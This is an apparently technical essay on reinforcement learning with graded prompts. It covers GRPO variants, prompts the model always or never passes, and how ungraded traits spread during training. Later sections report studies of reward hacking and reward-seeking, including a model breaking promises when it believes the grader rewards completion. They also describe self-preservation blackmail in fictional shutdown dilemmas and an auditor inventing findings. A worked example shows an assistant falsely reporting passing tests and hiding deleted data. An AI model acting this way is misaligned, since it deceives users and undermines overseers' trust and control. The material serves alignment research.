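An algorithm can also assign a non-zero advantage when every response in a group gets the same reward. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) does this with RL-ZVP (reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts). In an all-pass group, each token gets a positive advantage proportional to the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, when it chose that token. Pivotal choices in the reasoning therefore get more credit than predictable words. In all-fail groups, the advantages are negative.

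With equal numbers of rollouts, RL-ZVP averaged 33.9 on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, compared with 31.1 for GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter version, RL-ZVP scored 55.1 and GRPO scored 49.9. But the larger model initially solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, so groups in which every rollout failed provided much of its extra signal.

On the smaller model, the full method averaged 49.9 over three benchmarks, a version that ignored all-pass groups averaged 47.3, and GRPO averaged 46.8. About nine tenths of the difference between the first two comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The results also depend heavily on the size of the added advantages. Halving that size from the best setting reduced the average to 46.8, and tripling it reduced the average to 45.8.

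In theory, a model should learn little from all-pass groups, which contain no examples of what to avoid. If every passing answer gets the same positive advantage, the average update points in the direction that raises the pass rate, but its size is proportional to the failure rate e, just as in GRPO. The random part of the update, which reinforces whatever the model happened to write, doesn't shrink in the same way. Le and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they replaced the entropy-based values with a constant +1 or −1, the average was 46.9, almost the same as GRPO's.

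### Rewarding consistency and looking for failures

A developer who needs reliable behaviour can choose an objective that rewards it. Okonkwo and colleagues consider pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k for a prompt with pass rate p. When k = 8, this objective weights a small improvement in p about 8 times as heavily as the raw pass rate does if p is 0.999, but only 0.06 times as heavily if p is 0.5.

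The sampling rule mirrors the one for pass@k. Its target pass rate is 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.75 for k = 2 and 0.94 for k = 8. In Okonkwo and colleagues' experiments, targets like these improved performance on easy prompts but reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

An objective that gives more weight to rare failures still has few of them to learn from. At a failure rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight responses contain no failures. Heavier weights increase the effect of each failure, but they also make the updates noisier. The remaining option is to find prompts on which the model fails more often.

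Suppose a model admits that a file is missing 99.9% of the time. It fails only on the 1% of wordings in which the user mentions a deadline, where it invents the file's contents 10% of the time. If the program draws wordings at random, it needs about 1,400 rollouts for each mixed group. If it keeps returning to a deadline wording on which the model has already failed, it needs about 14. Most of the saving comes from recording where failures occurred, so a search can use many rollouts and still reduce the total.

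*Beyond Variance* (2026) selects prompts partly for their rare failures. It trains on two mathematics problems, one that the model usually solves and one that it rarely solves. The algorithm gives extra weight to the rare failures on the first and the rare successes on the second. Training on these two problems recovered a substantial fraction of the improvement from training on 1,209. The experiments measured general mathematical accuracy, but not whether the model stopped failing the easier problem.

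A search for failures also finds the grader's mistakes. If the model fails once in a thousand answers and the grader wrongly rejects one good answer in a thousand, about half of the failures found will be false. A developer should therefore check these failures before returning to the same prompts repeatedly.

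## What happens to prompts the model never passes?

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from the reward when every rollout in a group fails. The group may have been too small to include a rare success, the model may never produce the behaviour that earns the reward, or the prompt or its grader may be broken, so that even a good answer fails. Extra rollouts help only in the first case.

### Why more sampling isn't always the answer

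The table gives the chance of seeing at least one pass.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 128 rollouts | 1,024 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 28% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One pass is enough for an update, but on average small groups give hard prompts a much weaker update than large groups would. Bay and Yearick calculate that to get 95% of the large-group update, a group needs 11 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5, 36 at 0.1 and 69 at 0.05. When passes are rare, the group must be large enough to expect about 3.4 of them, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 needs roughly 340 rollouts.

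A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so few pass rates are exactly zero. In practice, a behaviour is missing if it wouldn't appear in as many rollouts as the developer can run. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), the starting model never found a correct path in a path-finding puzzle with ten branches of ten nodes each. Four training algorithms, including Dr. GRPO, earned no reward, even though two of them also estimated the value of intermediate steps, which made each update about five times slower. On a version with three branches of three nodes each, the model started with a pass rate of about 20%, and all four algorithms solved the task.

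More sampling can do harm when a prompt is broken. Suppose the answer key is wrong and the model gives the key's answer once in 200 attempts. A program that keeps sampling until an attempt passes will eventually get that answer and train the model to repeat it.

### What the filter hides

Total failure is obvious in an unfiltered run. *What Broke & Why* describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the starting model. The fix was to use an easier task, add a curriculum, and check before launch that the sampled groups contained both passes and fails.

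Dynamic sampling can hide the same problem when it affects only part of the pool. Suppose the model passes 70% of the prompts half the time and never passes the other 30%. The average reward is 35% over the whole pool but 50% over the filled batches, the same as if the pool had no impossible prompts. Impossible prompts increase the number of discarded groups, but so do mastered prompts. A developer therefore needs separate counts of all-pass and all-fail groups, preferably for each prompt.

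A filter that runs before training hides even more, because the deleted prompts never appear in the training logs. On Big-Math, such a filter would delete about 8,600 problems if it removed every one with no success in 64 attempts, and nobody would then check them for wrong answer keys.

### How test makers examine an item that everyone fails

A prompt the model never passes always gets the same score, so the correlations that *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses to find invalid questions are undefined, and the best-fitting difficulty is infinite.

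Test makers therefore have to find stronger examinees or inspect the item. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists two faults to look for: a wrong answer key, and an item that depends on something other than the intended skill, such as a formatting quirk. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes auditing as combining statistical screening with content checks.

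An item with a high difficulty estimate may be flawed. In *BenchMarker* (2026), questions from the AQUA benchmark with at least two writing flaws had an average difficulty of 0.24, compared with −0.25 for the rest. Items with writing flaws also tended to discriminate more, so searching for items with low discrimination could miss them.

A developer can investigate an all-fail prompt in a similar way, starting with the cheapest checks:

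1. Run a known good answer through the grader. If it fails, the grader or the answer key is broken.
2. Compare the failed answers. If most of them agree, the key may be wrong, though the model may also be making the same mistake each time.
3. Check whether a length limit cut the answers off, which can make an easy problem look hard.
4. Try a stronger model, or give the current model a hint. A legitimate pass suggests that the prompt works and the current model lacks the behaviour, or produces it very rarely.
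5. Draw more rollouts from the current model to see whether it ever succeeds unaided.

### Giving hard prompts more rollouts

*Reinforce-Ada* attributes all-fail groups mainly to too few rollouts. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% on a single attempt, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. It never solved the other 19%, and some of its rare successes may be lucky guesses, since the checker looks at only the final answer.

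The balanced version of the method samples each prompt in rounds until it has enough passes and fails or reaches 32 rollouts. It estimates the pass rate from all the rollouts but trains on only four, two passes and two fails where possible. It divides the update by the estimated pass rate, which gives hard prompts more weight.

| Method | Rollouts generated per prompt | Rollouts used for the update | Average score |
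|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 4 | 45.3 |
| GRPO | 8 | 8 | 46.1 |
| GRPO | 16 | 16 | 47.3 |
| Reinforce-Ada, balanced | about 8–10 | 4 | 47.6 |

Reinforce-Ada scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO at eight rollouts, which is the fairest comparison. DAPO scored 45.9. Compared with GRPO at four rollouts, Reinforce-Ada gained 1.1 to 1.3 points on three other models, but each update took 2.8 times as long on the 1.5B model and 1.6 times as long on a 7B model.

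These experiments don't test the method on missing behaviours, because the developers removed every prompt with no correct answer in 16 attempts before training. That rule also has a 44% chance of removing a prompt with a 5% pass rate, the kind that adaptive sampling should help with.

### Giving hard prompts more weight

Another option is to keep the number of rollouts fixed and give more weight to groups with few passes. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) tested several such schemes. The simplest, Linear-R, divides advantages by the group's mean reward, as Zyphra did. Unlike Zyphra's method, Linear-R gives every answer in an all-fail group an advantage of −1, which pushes the model away from all of them.

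| Training task | Starting accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles and multiplication | 2.5% | About 80% with asymmetric weights, 74% with GRPO |
| GSM8K, from a base model | 1.3% | Slightly better than GRPO |
| MATH, from an instruction-tuned model | 38% | All methods between 53% and 56% |
| DAPO-Math, from a reasoning model | about 30% | No clear difference |

The extra weight helped when the model started with almost no successes. On the number puzzles, the methods performed equally well until about 74% accuracy. After that, only the asymmetric ones kept improving. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar results.

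The theory in the paper fits this pattern. It follows the pass rate of a single prompt and limits the total weight a scheme can apply during training. Under that limit, GRPO's weights reach the target in the fewest updates. When the rollouts needed to find a success are also counted, the best weights favour low pass rates. From these formulas, GRPO's total for reaching a pass rate of 1 is only about 3% above the minimum when the prompt starts at 30%, but 34% above it from 3% and nearly three times the minimum from 0.1%. The theory treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't establish that any of these weights raises a shared ability fastest.

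All-fail groups contributed part of the gain. When Heckel and colleagues gave these groups zero weight in one of their schemes, training became less stable and the score fell, though it stayed above GRPO's. On GSM8K, however, they had to ignore all-fail groups for the first 50 or 100 steps because these groups dominated the update. With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 1.3%, about 81% of groups would be all-fail if every problem were equally hard.

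Penalising failures can't reliably teach a model a behaviour it lacks. The gradient directions of all possible answers average to zero, so moving away from the average failure raises the pass rate. But in the two-parameter model, the size of this push along ability is only a·p, which is 0.01a at a pass rate of 1% and zero if the model never succeeds. The rest of the push is random, away from whichever answers the model happened to write. RL-ZVP, which also penalises all-fail groups, has the same limitation. Under Linear-R, a broken prompt keeps its full weight throughout training, while sound prompts lose weight as the model masters them.

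### Hints that make a prompt contested

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually produced at least one correct answer on about 6% of them. Rewarding more varied wording didn't increase that share, and it made the model's outputs increasingly random. Training for pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, did worse than ordinary training. It multiplies the gradient of the pass rate by at most k, which helps little when that gradient is almost zero.

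Their own method gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution and asks it to continue:

1. Try several opening sections of the solution and keep the shortest one that leads to at least one success.
2. If none works, use a random section shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Train on equal numbers of problems with and without the hint.

The algorithm rewards only what the model writes itself, so the model never learns to copy the hint. After this training, the model solved 10% more of the hard training problems at least once in 16 attempts. Its accuracy on competition benchmarks rose from 48% to as much as 58%.

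In item response terms, a hint turns a prompt into an easier item, but the new item may measure a different ability. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or revisit the hint, it solved more of the hinted problems but fewer of the original ones, which suggests that the two can measure different abilities. They argue that a model that restates the hint and goes back over its steps learns to reach similar points in a solution without help.

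An earlier version of the work, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, also found that longer hints were worse. When every hint contained the first quarter of the solution, the share of unsolved problems fell no faster than in ordinary training. SEELE, which adjusts hint length to reach a target pass rate, would need a similar check on the problems with the hints removed.

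### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Supervised training on demonstrations can teach a behaviour that the model never produces, because it directly raises the probability of the demonstrated text. The model doesn't have to master the behaviour this way before reinforcement learning can improve it further. At a pass rate of 5%, 56% of groups of 16 attempts already contain at least one success.

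In Qu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained for long on human-written solutions memorised them and explored little afterwards. When training stopped early, the model didn't write reliably in either its own style or the humans'. The earlier version of the work compared three sources of demonstrations: humans, the stronger model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model's own successful answers, written with the help of hints. The model's own answers worked best, but the untrained model often did better than models trained on any of the three.

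Reinforcement learning after supervised training on those hint-assisted answers did better. On the training problems, it beat the method that uses hints during reinforcement learning, but it did worse on held-out problems, perhaps because the hint-assisted answers taught the model particular solutions more than a general skill.

In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) also use the model's own writing. They give the model each problem's correct answer, ask it to explain how to get there, and train it on the explanation during reinforcement learning. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 23% of problems within four attempts, compared with 12% when expert solutions replaced the explanations and 2% with plain GRPO. The model's own explanations are more probable under the model than expert solutions are, so they may be easier to learn from. But the method relies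 on the answer key, and if the key is wrong, the model will learn to justify a wrong answer.

### Do hard prompts become contested by themselves?

A developer might ignore all-fail prompts, hoping that training on easier ones will enable the model to pass them. This is plausible if both kinds of prompt depend on the same ability. On Rasch's curve, a prompt's pass rate rises from 0.1% to 10% when ability rises by 4.7 units, even if the model never trains on that prompt.

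The pool must contain enough prompts of intermediate difficulty to produce that rise. Suppose it has only two kinds of prompt, four units of difficulty apart. When the model is halfway between them, it passes 88% of one kind and 12% of the other, and groups of eight still give about half the largest possible update. If the two kinds are ten units apart, the pass rates at the halfway point are 99.3% and 0.7%, and the average update is about 1/27 of the largest, so training almost stops there.

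Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for problems made of many dependent steps in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They prove that, in a simplified setting, learning to solve problems of one length helps the model learn the next length if the lengths increase gradually. If the next problems are much longer, progress stops for a long time and then resumes suddenly.

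They also trained language models to multiply numbers, with eight rollouts per prompt and no drift penalty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. With only five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. In a mixture with small steps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy improved on one length after another, with some progress even on the hardest. With wide gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

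Multiplication is a favourable case because every length uses the same procedure. On more varied problems, Qu and colleagues got the opposite result. They mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off lower than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Adding problems with a 60% pass rate was worse still. They attribute this to ray interference, in which updates from problems the model can already solve hold back progress on the others.

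In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning of the hard one considerably. A related easy problem did less harm, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped. The difference suggests that shared skills matter, but the gap in difficulty could also explain why the larger mixture failed. That mixture had easy problems with a 30% pass rate, hard problems with no success in 128 attempts, and nothing in between.

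Training near the model's current level may also take too long to reach the hardest prompts. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses this approach for number puzzles and decimal arithmetic. It reports that after 200 updates, the gains were mainly on easy and medium problems, with little difference between methods on hard ones.

Some prompts can even become harder for the model during training. The earlier version of *POPE* describes an ordinary run in which the share of problems with no success in 16 attempts first fell and then rose. After about 150 updates, the model failed some problems that the starting model had solved. The measure exaggerates small declines, since a fall in pass rate from 10% to 5% raises the chance of failing all 16 attempts from 19% to 44%. Still, the result suggests that hard prompts don't always get easier.

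A drift penalty may make this worse, because in an all-fail group the update contains only the penalty's pull towards the original model. Zhou, Li and colleagues warn that the model can regress as a result, citing earlier work that calls the effect "unlearning". Their own scores can't establish a decline, because they compare different numbers of attempts. After GRPO the model solved 2% of the hardest problems within four attempts, but for the starting model they report only 4% within 64 attempts and 9% within 128.

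The penalty has no average effect while the model still matches the original, so it can undo progress made during the run but can't by itself explain a fall below the starting level. Interference from other prompts could cause such a fall. Dropping the penalty on all-fail groups would stop the pull toward the original model on those prompts, but it wouldn't give the model a way to solve them.

Even when skill on easier prompts carries over to harder ones, the model can't train further on a hard prompt that a filter deleted at the start unless the developer retests the deleted prompts with later checkpoints.

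## What does this mean for instilling an intended behaviour?

Honesty is harder to grade than arithmetic. It is a tendency that should hold across many situations, including ones that no training prompt covers, but a grader marks one answer at a time. Staying within a user's instructions is hard to grade for the same reason. The experiments with biased graders suggest that, for traits like these, reinforcement learning on contested prompts strengthens whatever separates rewarded rollouts from unrewarded ones, whether or not the developer intended it.

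### Traits that spread without a reward

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply it to language models. Their population is the set of answers a model might give. Each answer has a trait score s, such as 1 for confident wording and 0 for hedged wording, and a training update multiplies the answer's probability by some factor ω. The average trait score then changes by

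Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the factor and the score. It is positive if the update mostly favours answers that have the trait.

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a prompt, two confident and two hedged. An update moves the confident answers to 35% and 25%, and the hedged ones to 25% and 15%. This multiplies the four probabilities by 1.4, 1, 1 and 0.6. The covariance of these factors with confidence is 0.1, which equals the rise in the share of confident answers from 50% to 60%. The grader may have ignored wording, and perhaps the most accurate answer happened to be confident and the least accurate one hedged. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking".

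The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the text of the answer stays the same, such as a pattern of activity inside the model. That term is zero for any trait a reader could judge from the text.

The covariance is with ω and not directly with the reward. The two can differ because an update from one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. Within one group, the link to the reward is simpler. If each answer's probability moved in proportion to its advantage, GRPO would push a trait by

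σ × (share of passes with the trait − share of fails with the trait).

This push is zero for a unanimous group. It is also zero for a mixed group in which all the answers have the trait or none do.

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a simple model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. They kept the rewards the same and varied the correlation between quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

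### Copying a suggestion

They then trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options, and rewarded only correct answers. In five versions of the training, each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as "My guess is B". The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A control version had no suggestions. They ran each version three times, for 100 updates each time, and every update used eight answers to each of 16 new questions.

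Soubki and colleagues measured copying by showing the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong suggestions, and checking whether its answers followed the suggestion. By the end of training, the model copied almost every wrong suggestion in one of the three runs with 50% reliable suggestions, two of three at 75%, and two of three at 90%. In runs with less reliable suggestions or none, wrong suggestions had almost no effect.

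A short calculation explains the threshold. Suppose the model copies the suggestion in a share c of its answers and otherwise works out the answer itself, getting it right a share r of the time. If suggestions are right a share h of the time, the average covariance between copying and passing, before GRPO's division by σ, is

c(1 − c)(h − r).

Copying therefore grows when the suggestions are more reliable than the model's own working. A model that began by guessing would have r = 25%, so it would gain from copying suggestions that are right half the time, but not ones that are right a quarter of the time. But the model was also learning arithmetic, which raises r, and the control reached 99% accuracy on questions without suggestions. Once r exceeds h, copying is rewarded less often than working out the answer. Runs under the same conditions may have ended so differently because the result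 depended on whether the model learned to copy or to do the arithmetic faster early on.

If the model learns to always copy the suggestion, GRPO can hardly reverse it. All eight answers in a group will then choose the same option, so they all pass when the suggestion is right and all fail when it is wrong. With suggestions that are right 90% of the time, this model would score 90% in training and learn nothing more. Dynamic sampling could search for the rare groups that contain an independent answer, but on average those groups would weaken copying only if the model's own working had become more reliable than the suggestions.

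Across all versions, the sum of the covariances matched the measured change in copying to within 0.016. This checks the measurements more than it tests a theory, because the equation is an identity and can fail only through sampling error. The equation also uses the model's probabilities after the update, so it can account for a change only after it has happened.

A second experiment came closer to predicting the effects of training. Soubki and colleagues picked 15 features of the internal activity of Qwen3.5-2B-Base and measured how each one correlated with correct answers before training. During 20 GRPO updates on school mathematics, the five features with positive correlations generally became more active, the five with negative correlations generally became less active, and the five with correlations near zero changed little overall. The changes levelled off after three to five updates,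 while accuracy kept improving. The initial correlations therefore predicted the direction of the changes but not their size.

### Siding with the grader

A tendency to do whatever the grader rewards could spread in this way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the grader is sound, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, so the reward can't favour either. When the grader is flawed, the reward-seeking model passes more often.

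To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models came from two stages of an OpenAI o3 reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

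| Stage of the run | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was honest mostly when it believed honesty earned the reward. The same trend appeared for trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences influenced later checkpoints more, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

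The variety of training tasks may affect which traits spread. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

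Suppose training produces 1,000 mixed groups. If they all come from one environment, all 1,000 can reinforce a habit that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only ten can reinforce each local habit, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. Genuine honesty is also such a strategy. Variety therefore favours general traits over local habits, but the graders still determine which general trait training reinforces.

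None of this evidence comes from comparing prompts with different pass rates. Soubki and colleagues generated their questions at random, and Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run. The prediction about variety concerns the range of environments, not how often the model passes in them. The effect of selecting contested prompts is therefore an inference from results about what the reward can strengthen within a group.

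### Three kinds of honesty prompt

Consider a coding assistant that should be honest about its own work. Its training pool has equal numbers of three kinds of prompt:

- The user asks for a summary of a file that doesn't exist. The model always says that the file is missing.
- The user asks whether the tests pass, but the model couldn't run them. Half of its answers admit this, and the other half report a pass.
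- The user asks for a progress report after the model has deleted some data by mistake. None of its answers mention the deletion.

Half of the answers to every prompt are confidently worded and half are hedged, regardless of whether they are honest.

If the grader checks only honesty, the model always passes the missing-file prompts and always fails the deleted-data prompts, so the whole reward update comes from the question about the tests. The model becomes more honest about tests, as intended. But the main difference between its honest and dishonest answers to that question may be that it reread its log before giving the honest ones. Training would then strengthen the habit of rereading the log, which would not make the model volunteer bad news about the deleted data.

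Now suppose the grader also passes confident answers more often than hedged ones.

| Answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Honest and confident | 95% |
| Honest and hedged | 75% |
| Dishonest and confident | 25% |
| Dishonest and hedged | 5% |

This grader is mostly right, because being honest raises the chance of passing by 70 percentage points and sounding confident raises it by only 20. The next table uses the formula for GRPO's push on a trait, averaged over groups of eight responses.

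| Prompt | Honest answers | Pass rate | Mixed groups | Push towards honesty | Push towards confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | 100% | 85% | 73% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Tests not run | 50% | 50% | 99% | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Deleted data | 0% | 15% | 73% | 0 | 0.11 |

All three kinds of prompt are now contested, but the model can learn honesty from only one of them. Over the whole pool, the push towards confidence (0.31) is almost as strong as the push towards honesty (0.32). On the deleted-data prompts, the model learns to give its misleading report more confidently. If the pool were 60% missing-file prompts, 25% test prompts and 15% deleted-data prompts, the push towards confidence would be 1.3 times as strong as the push towards honesty.

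The balance gets worse during training. As the model becomes honest about the tests, the test prompts become like the missing-file ones and stop pushing it towards honesty. The push towards confidence continues until nearly every answer is confident. If being honest sometimes requires the model to say that it isn't sure, this could undo part of the earlier gain.

Dynamic sampling doesn't help, because it keeps the mixed groups from all three kinds of prompt. A filter for pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 would help in this case. With groups of eight, it would keep only those with three to five passes. That would remove most groups from the missing-file and deleted-data prompts, leaving honesty with about 2.2 times the push of confidence. But this works only because the preference for confidence is weak. If the grader passed 90% of confident honest answers and 10% of hedged honest ones, the missing-file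 prompts would have a 50% pass rate, and the filter would keep most of their groups.

Something similar happened when Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first scored each investigation on its own, with one reward for how concerning the findings were and another, pass-or-fail reward on models with a planted behaviour. Both rewards failed, because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

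Comparing two investigations of the same model worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In their best version, these models made up half of each batch. Any finding the auditor invents about such a model is wrong, so confident invention and good auditing lead to different results there.

### When a split group reflects a vague rule

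A model that grades with a rubric has to interpret it, whereas an answer checker for arithmetic applies a clear rule. A group of responses may therefore get mixed grades because the rubric is ambiguous.

Suppose a rubric requires the assistant to stay within the user's instructions. A user asks the assistant to fix one bug, and in all eight rollouts it fixes the bug and corrects a spelling mistake in a nearby comment. If the rubric doesn't cover harmless extras, the grader might pass four rollouts and fail the other four. The prompt then looks ideally contested even though the model did the same thing every time. Like a coin-flip prompt, it can stay in the batch long after the model has mastered the clear cases.

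The split matters more if the answers differ in some minor way. For example, the grader may tend to pass answers that mention the spelling correction and fail those that don't. Training would then teach the model that extra edits are fine if it announces them, which may be a sensible rule but isn't one the developer chose.

Developers can detect much of this by grading each answer twice. In the honesty example, the two marks would agree 76.5% of the time on both the missing-file prompts and the test prompts. But chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement on the missing-file prompts, because most of those answers pass, and 50% on the test prompts. The correlation between the two marks is therefore 0.08 for the missing-file prompts and 0.53 for the test prompts. A low correlation means that the split between passes and fails mostly reflects the grader's inconsistency, and the developer should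 clarify the rule or remove the prompt.

Grading the same answers repeatedly can't reveal a consistent bias in the grader. A grader that passed every confident answer and failed every hedged one would give the same grades every time. A developer needs a different grader, a reworded rubric or people who read the answers to find this kind of error.

Graders that give numerical scores create another problem. When scores run from 0 to 9, the answers in a group rarely all get the same score, so most prompts look contested. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference between large and small disagreements. If seven answers score 8 and one scores 9, the best answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one of eight to pass a test. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller difference in scores would give a smaller advantage.

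Zhong (2026) tested an extreme case of vague criteria in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. Qwen3.5-2B answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and rated each of its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria. GRPO used the ratings as rewards. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet each ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one type became a party loyalist, and one learned to write that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and the grader changed along with the model, unlike a fixed judge. Still, the rewards varied enough for the models to learn from them, and no rule gave the runs a common direction.

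### Higher scores without a changed trait

A pass rate can rise because the model has improved or because its answers only look better. Suppose training in the honesty example made every answer confident and changed nothing else. The pass rate would rise by ten points on all three kinds of prompt, from 85% to 95%, from 50% to 60% and from 15% to 25%, although the model would be no more honest. New prompts with the same grader would show the same gain.

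Even with a sound grader, the model may improve only in situations that resemble the training prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of these tests.

They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only answers in which the model behaved well, and trained on about 10,000 of them, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then added instructions that made the model discuss its values when writing its training answers, and removed those instructions before training. With the best version, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data, to about 1%.

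However, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits covering a wider range of behaviour. In item response theory terms, the test items had become easier for this model without much change in the underlying trait. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that a developer who trains on cases like the test loses a way to detect the problem.

In a different dataset, the user rather than the model faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model did better on an older version of the audit.

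Most of these experiments used supervised training, though Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning and changed the mix of prompts. They took ordinary chat prompts with harmful requests, kept the requests the same, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. Mixing in these versions made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, by a small but significant amount. The experiment tested variety, not pass rates, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't drop a prompt merely because another prompt makes the same request.

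Reinforcement learning can also produce broader changes. OpenAI reported broad improvements after training a model on realistic conversations that tested honesty, openness to correction and other traits under pressure, ambiguity or competing incentives. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this result with open models. After 100 GRPO updates, GPT-OSS-20B improved on subjects left out of training and on other alignment tests. Two other models improved much less, and Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training data weren't good enough for those models or that newer models had less room to improve. If they had less room to improve, more demanding situations might help, because a model that already behaves well produces few groups in which the answers differ in honesty.

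### Choosing tests, checks and demonstrations

For a disposition, the most important prompts may be ones left out of training. A developer can set aside a test set that represents the situations expected in use, including those the model always handles well and those it always gets wrong. The set should keep its original proportions even if the training batches don't. It should also include situations of a different kind from the training prompts, as in the audits by Kutasov and colleagues. A different grader should score the test set, so that a bias in the training grader doesn't inflate both the training and test scores. The developer should also look at results separately for each kind of situation. In the honesty example, the average could rise because the model reports truthfully about its tests, even though it still hides every deletion.

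During training, the developer can check which traits separate passes from failures. The developer lists traits to check, such as honesty, confident wording, length and remarks about the grader, and a person or a second model labels a sample of rollouts from mixed groups for each trait. The developer then compares how common each trait is among the passes and failures of the same prompts. With about 200 passes and 200 failures, or 50 evenly split groups of eight, the measured difference is accurate to within about ten percentage points. That would be enough to detect the difference in the honesty example, where confident answers make up 56% of the passes and 17% of the failures on missing-file prompts, though the groups in that example are unevenly split and so need a larger sample.

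This comparison uses the rewards from before the update, so it can serve as a warning, unlike the Price equation, whose factors are known only afterwards. It misses effects that spread from other prompts and any trait that isn't on the list, so the developer should also track how common each trait is on the held-out tests.

Once the developer has found an unwanted trait, the most direct response is to correct the grader. The developer can also add prompts on which the trait and the intended behaviour lead to different rewards, such as arithmetic questions with wrong suggestions. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will also score well on the new prompts. Soubki and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for the trait from the reward, but this makes the trait's detector part of the grader, so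 the model may learn to hide the trait from the detector.

Reinforcement learning has no honest answers to reinforce on the deleted-data prompts, but demonstrations can supply them, as they can for other all-fail prompts. A developer could write progress reports that disclose the deletion, train the model on them until it sometimes discloses the deletion unaided, and then continue with reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates more generally how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what the training strengthens.

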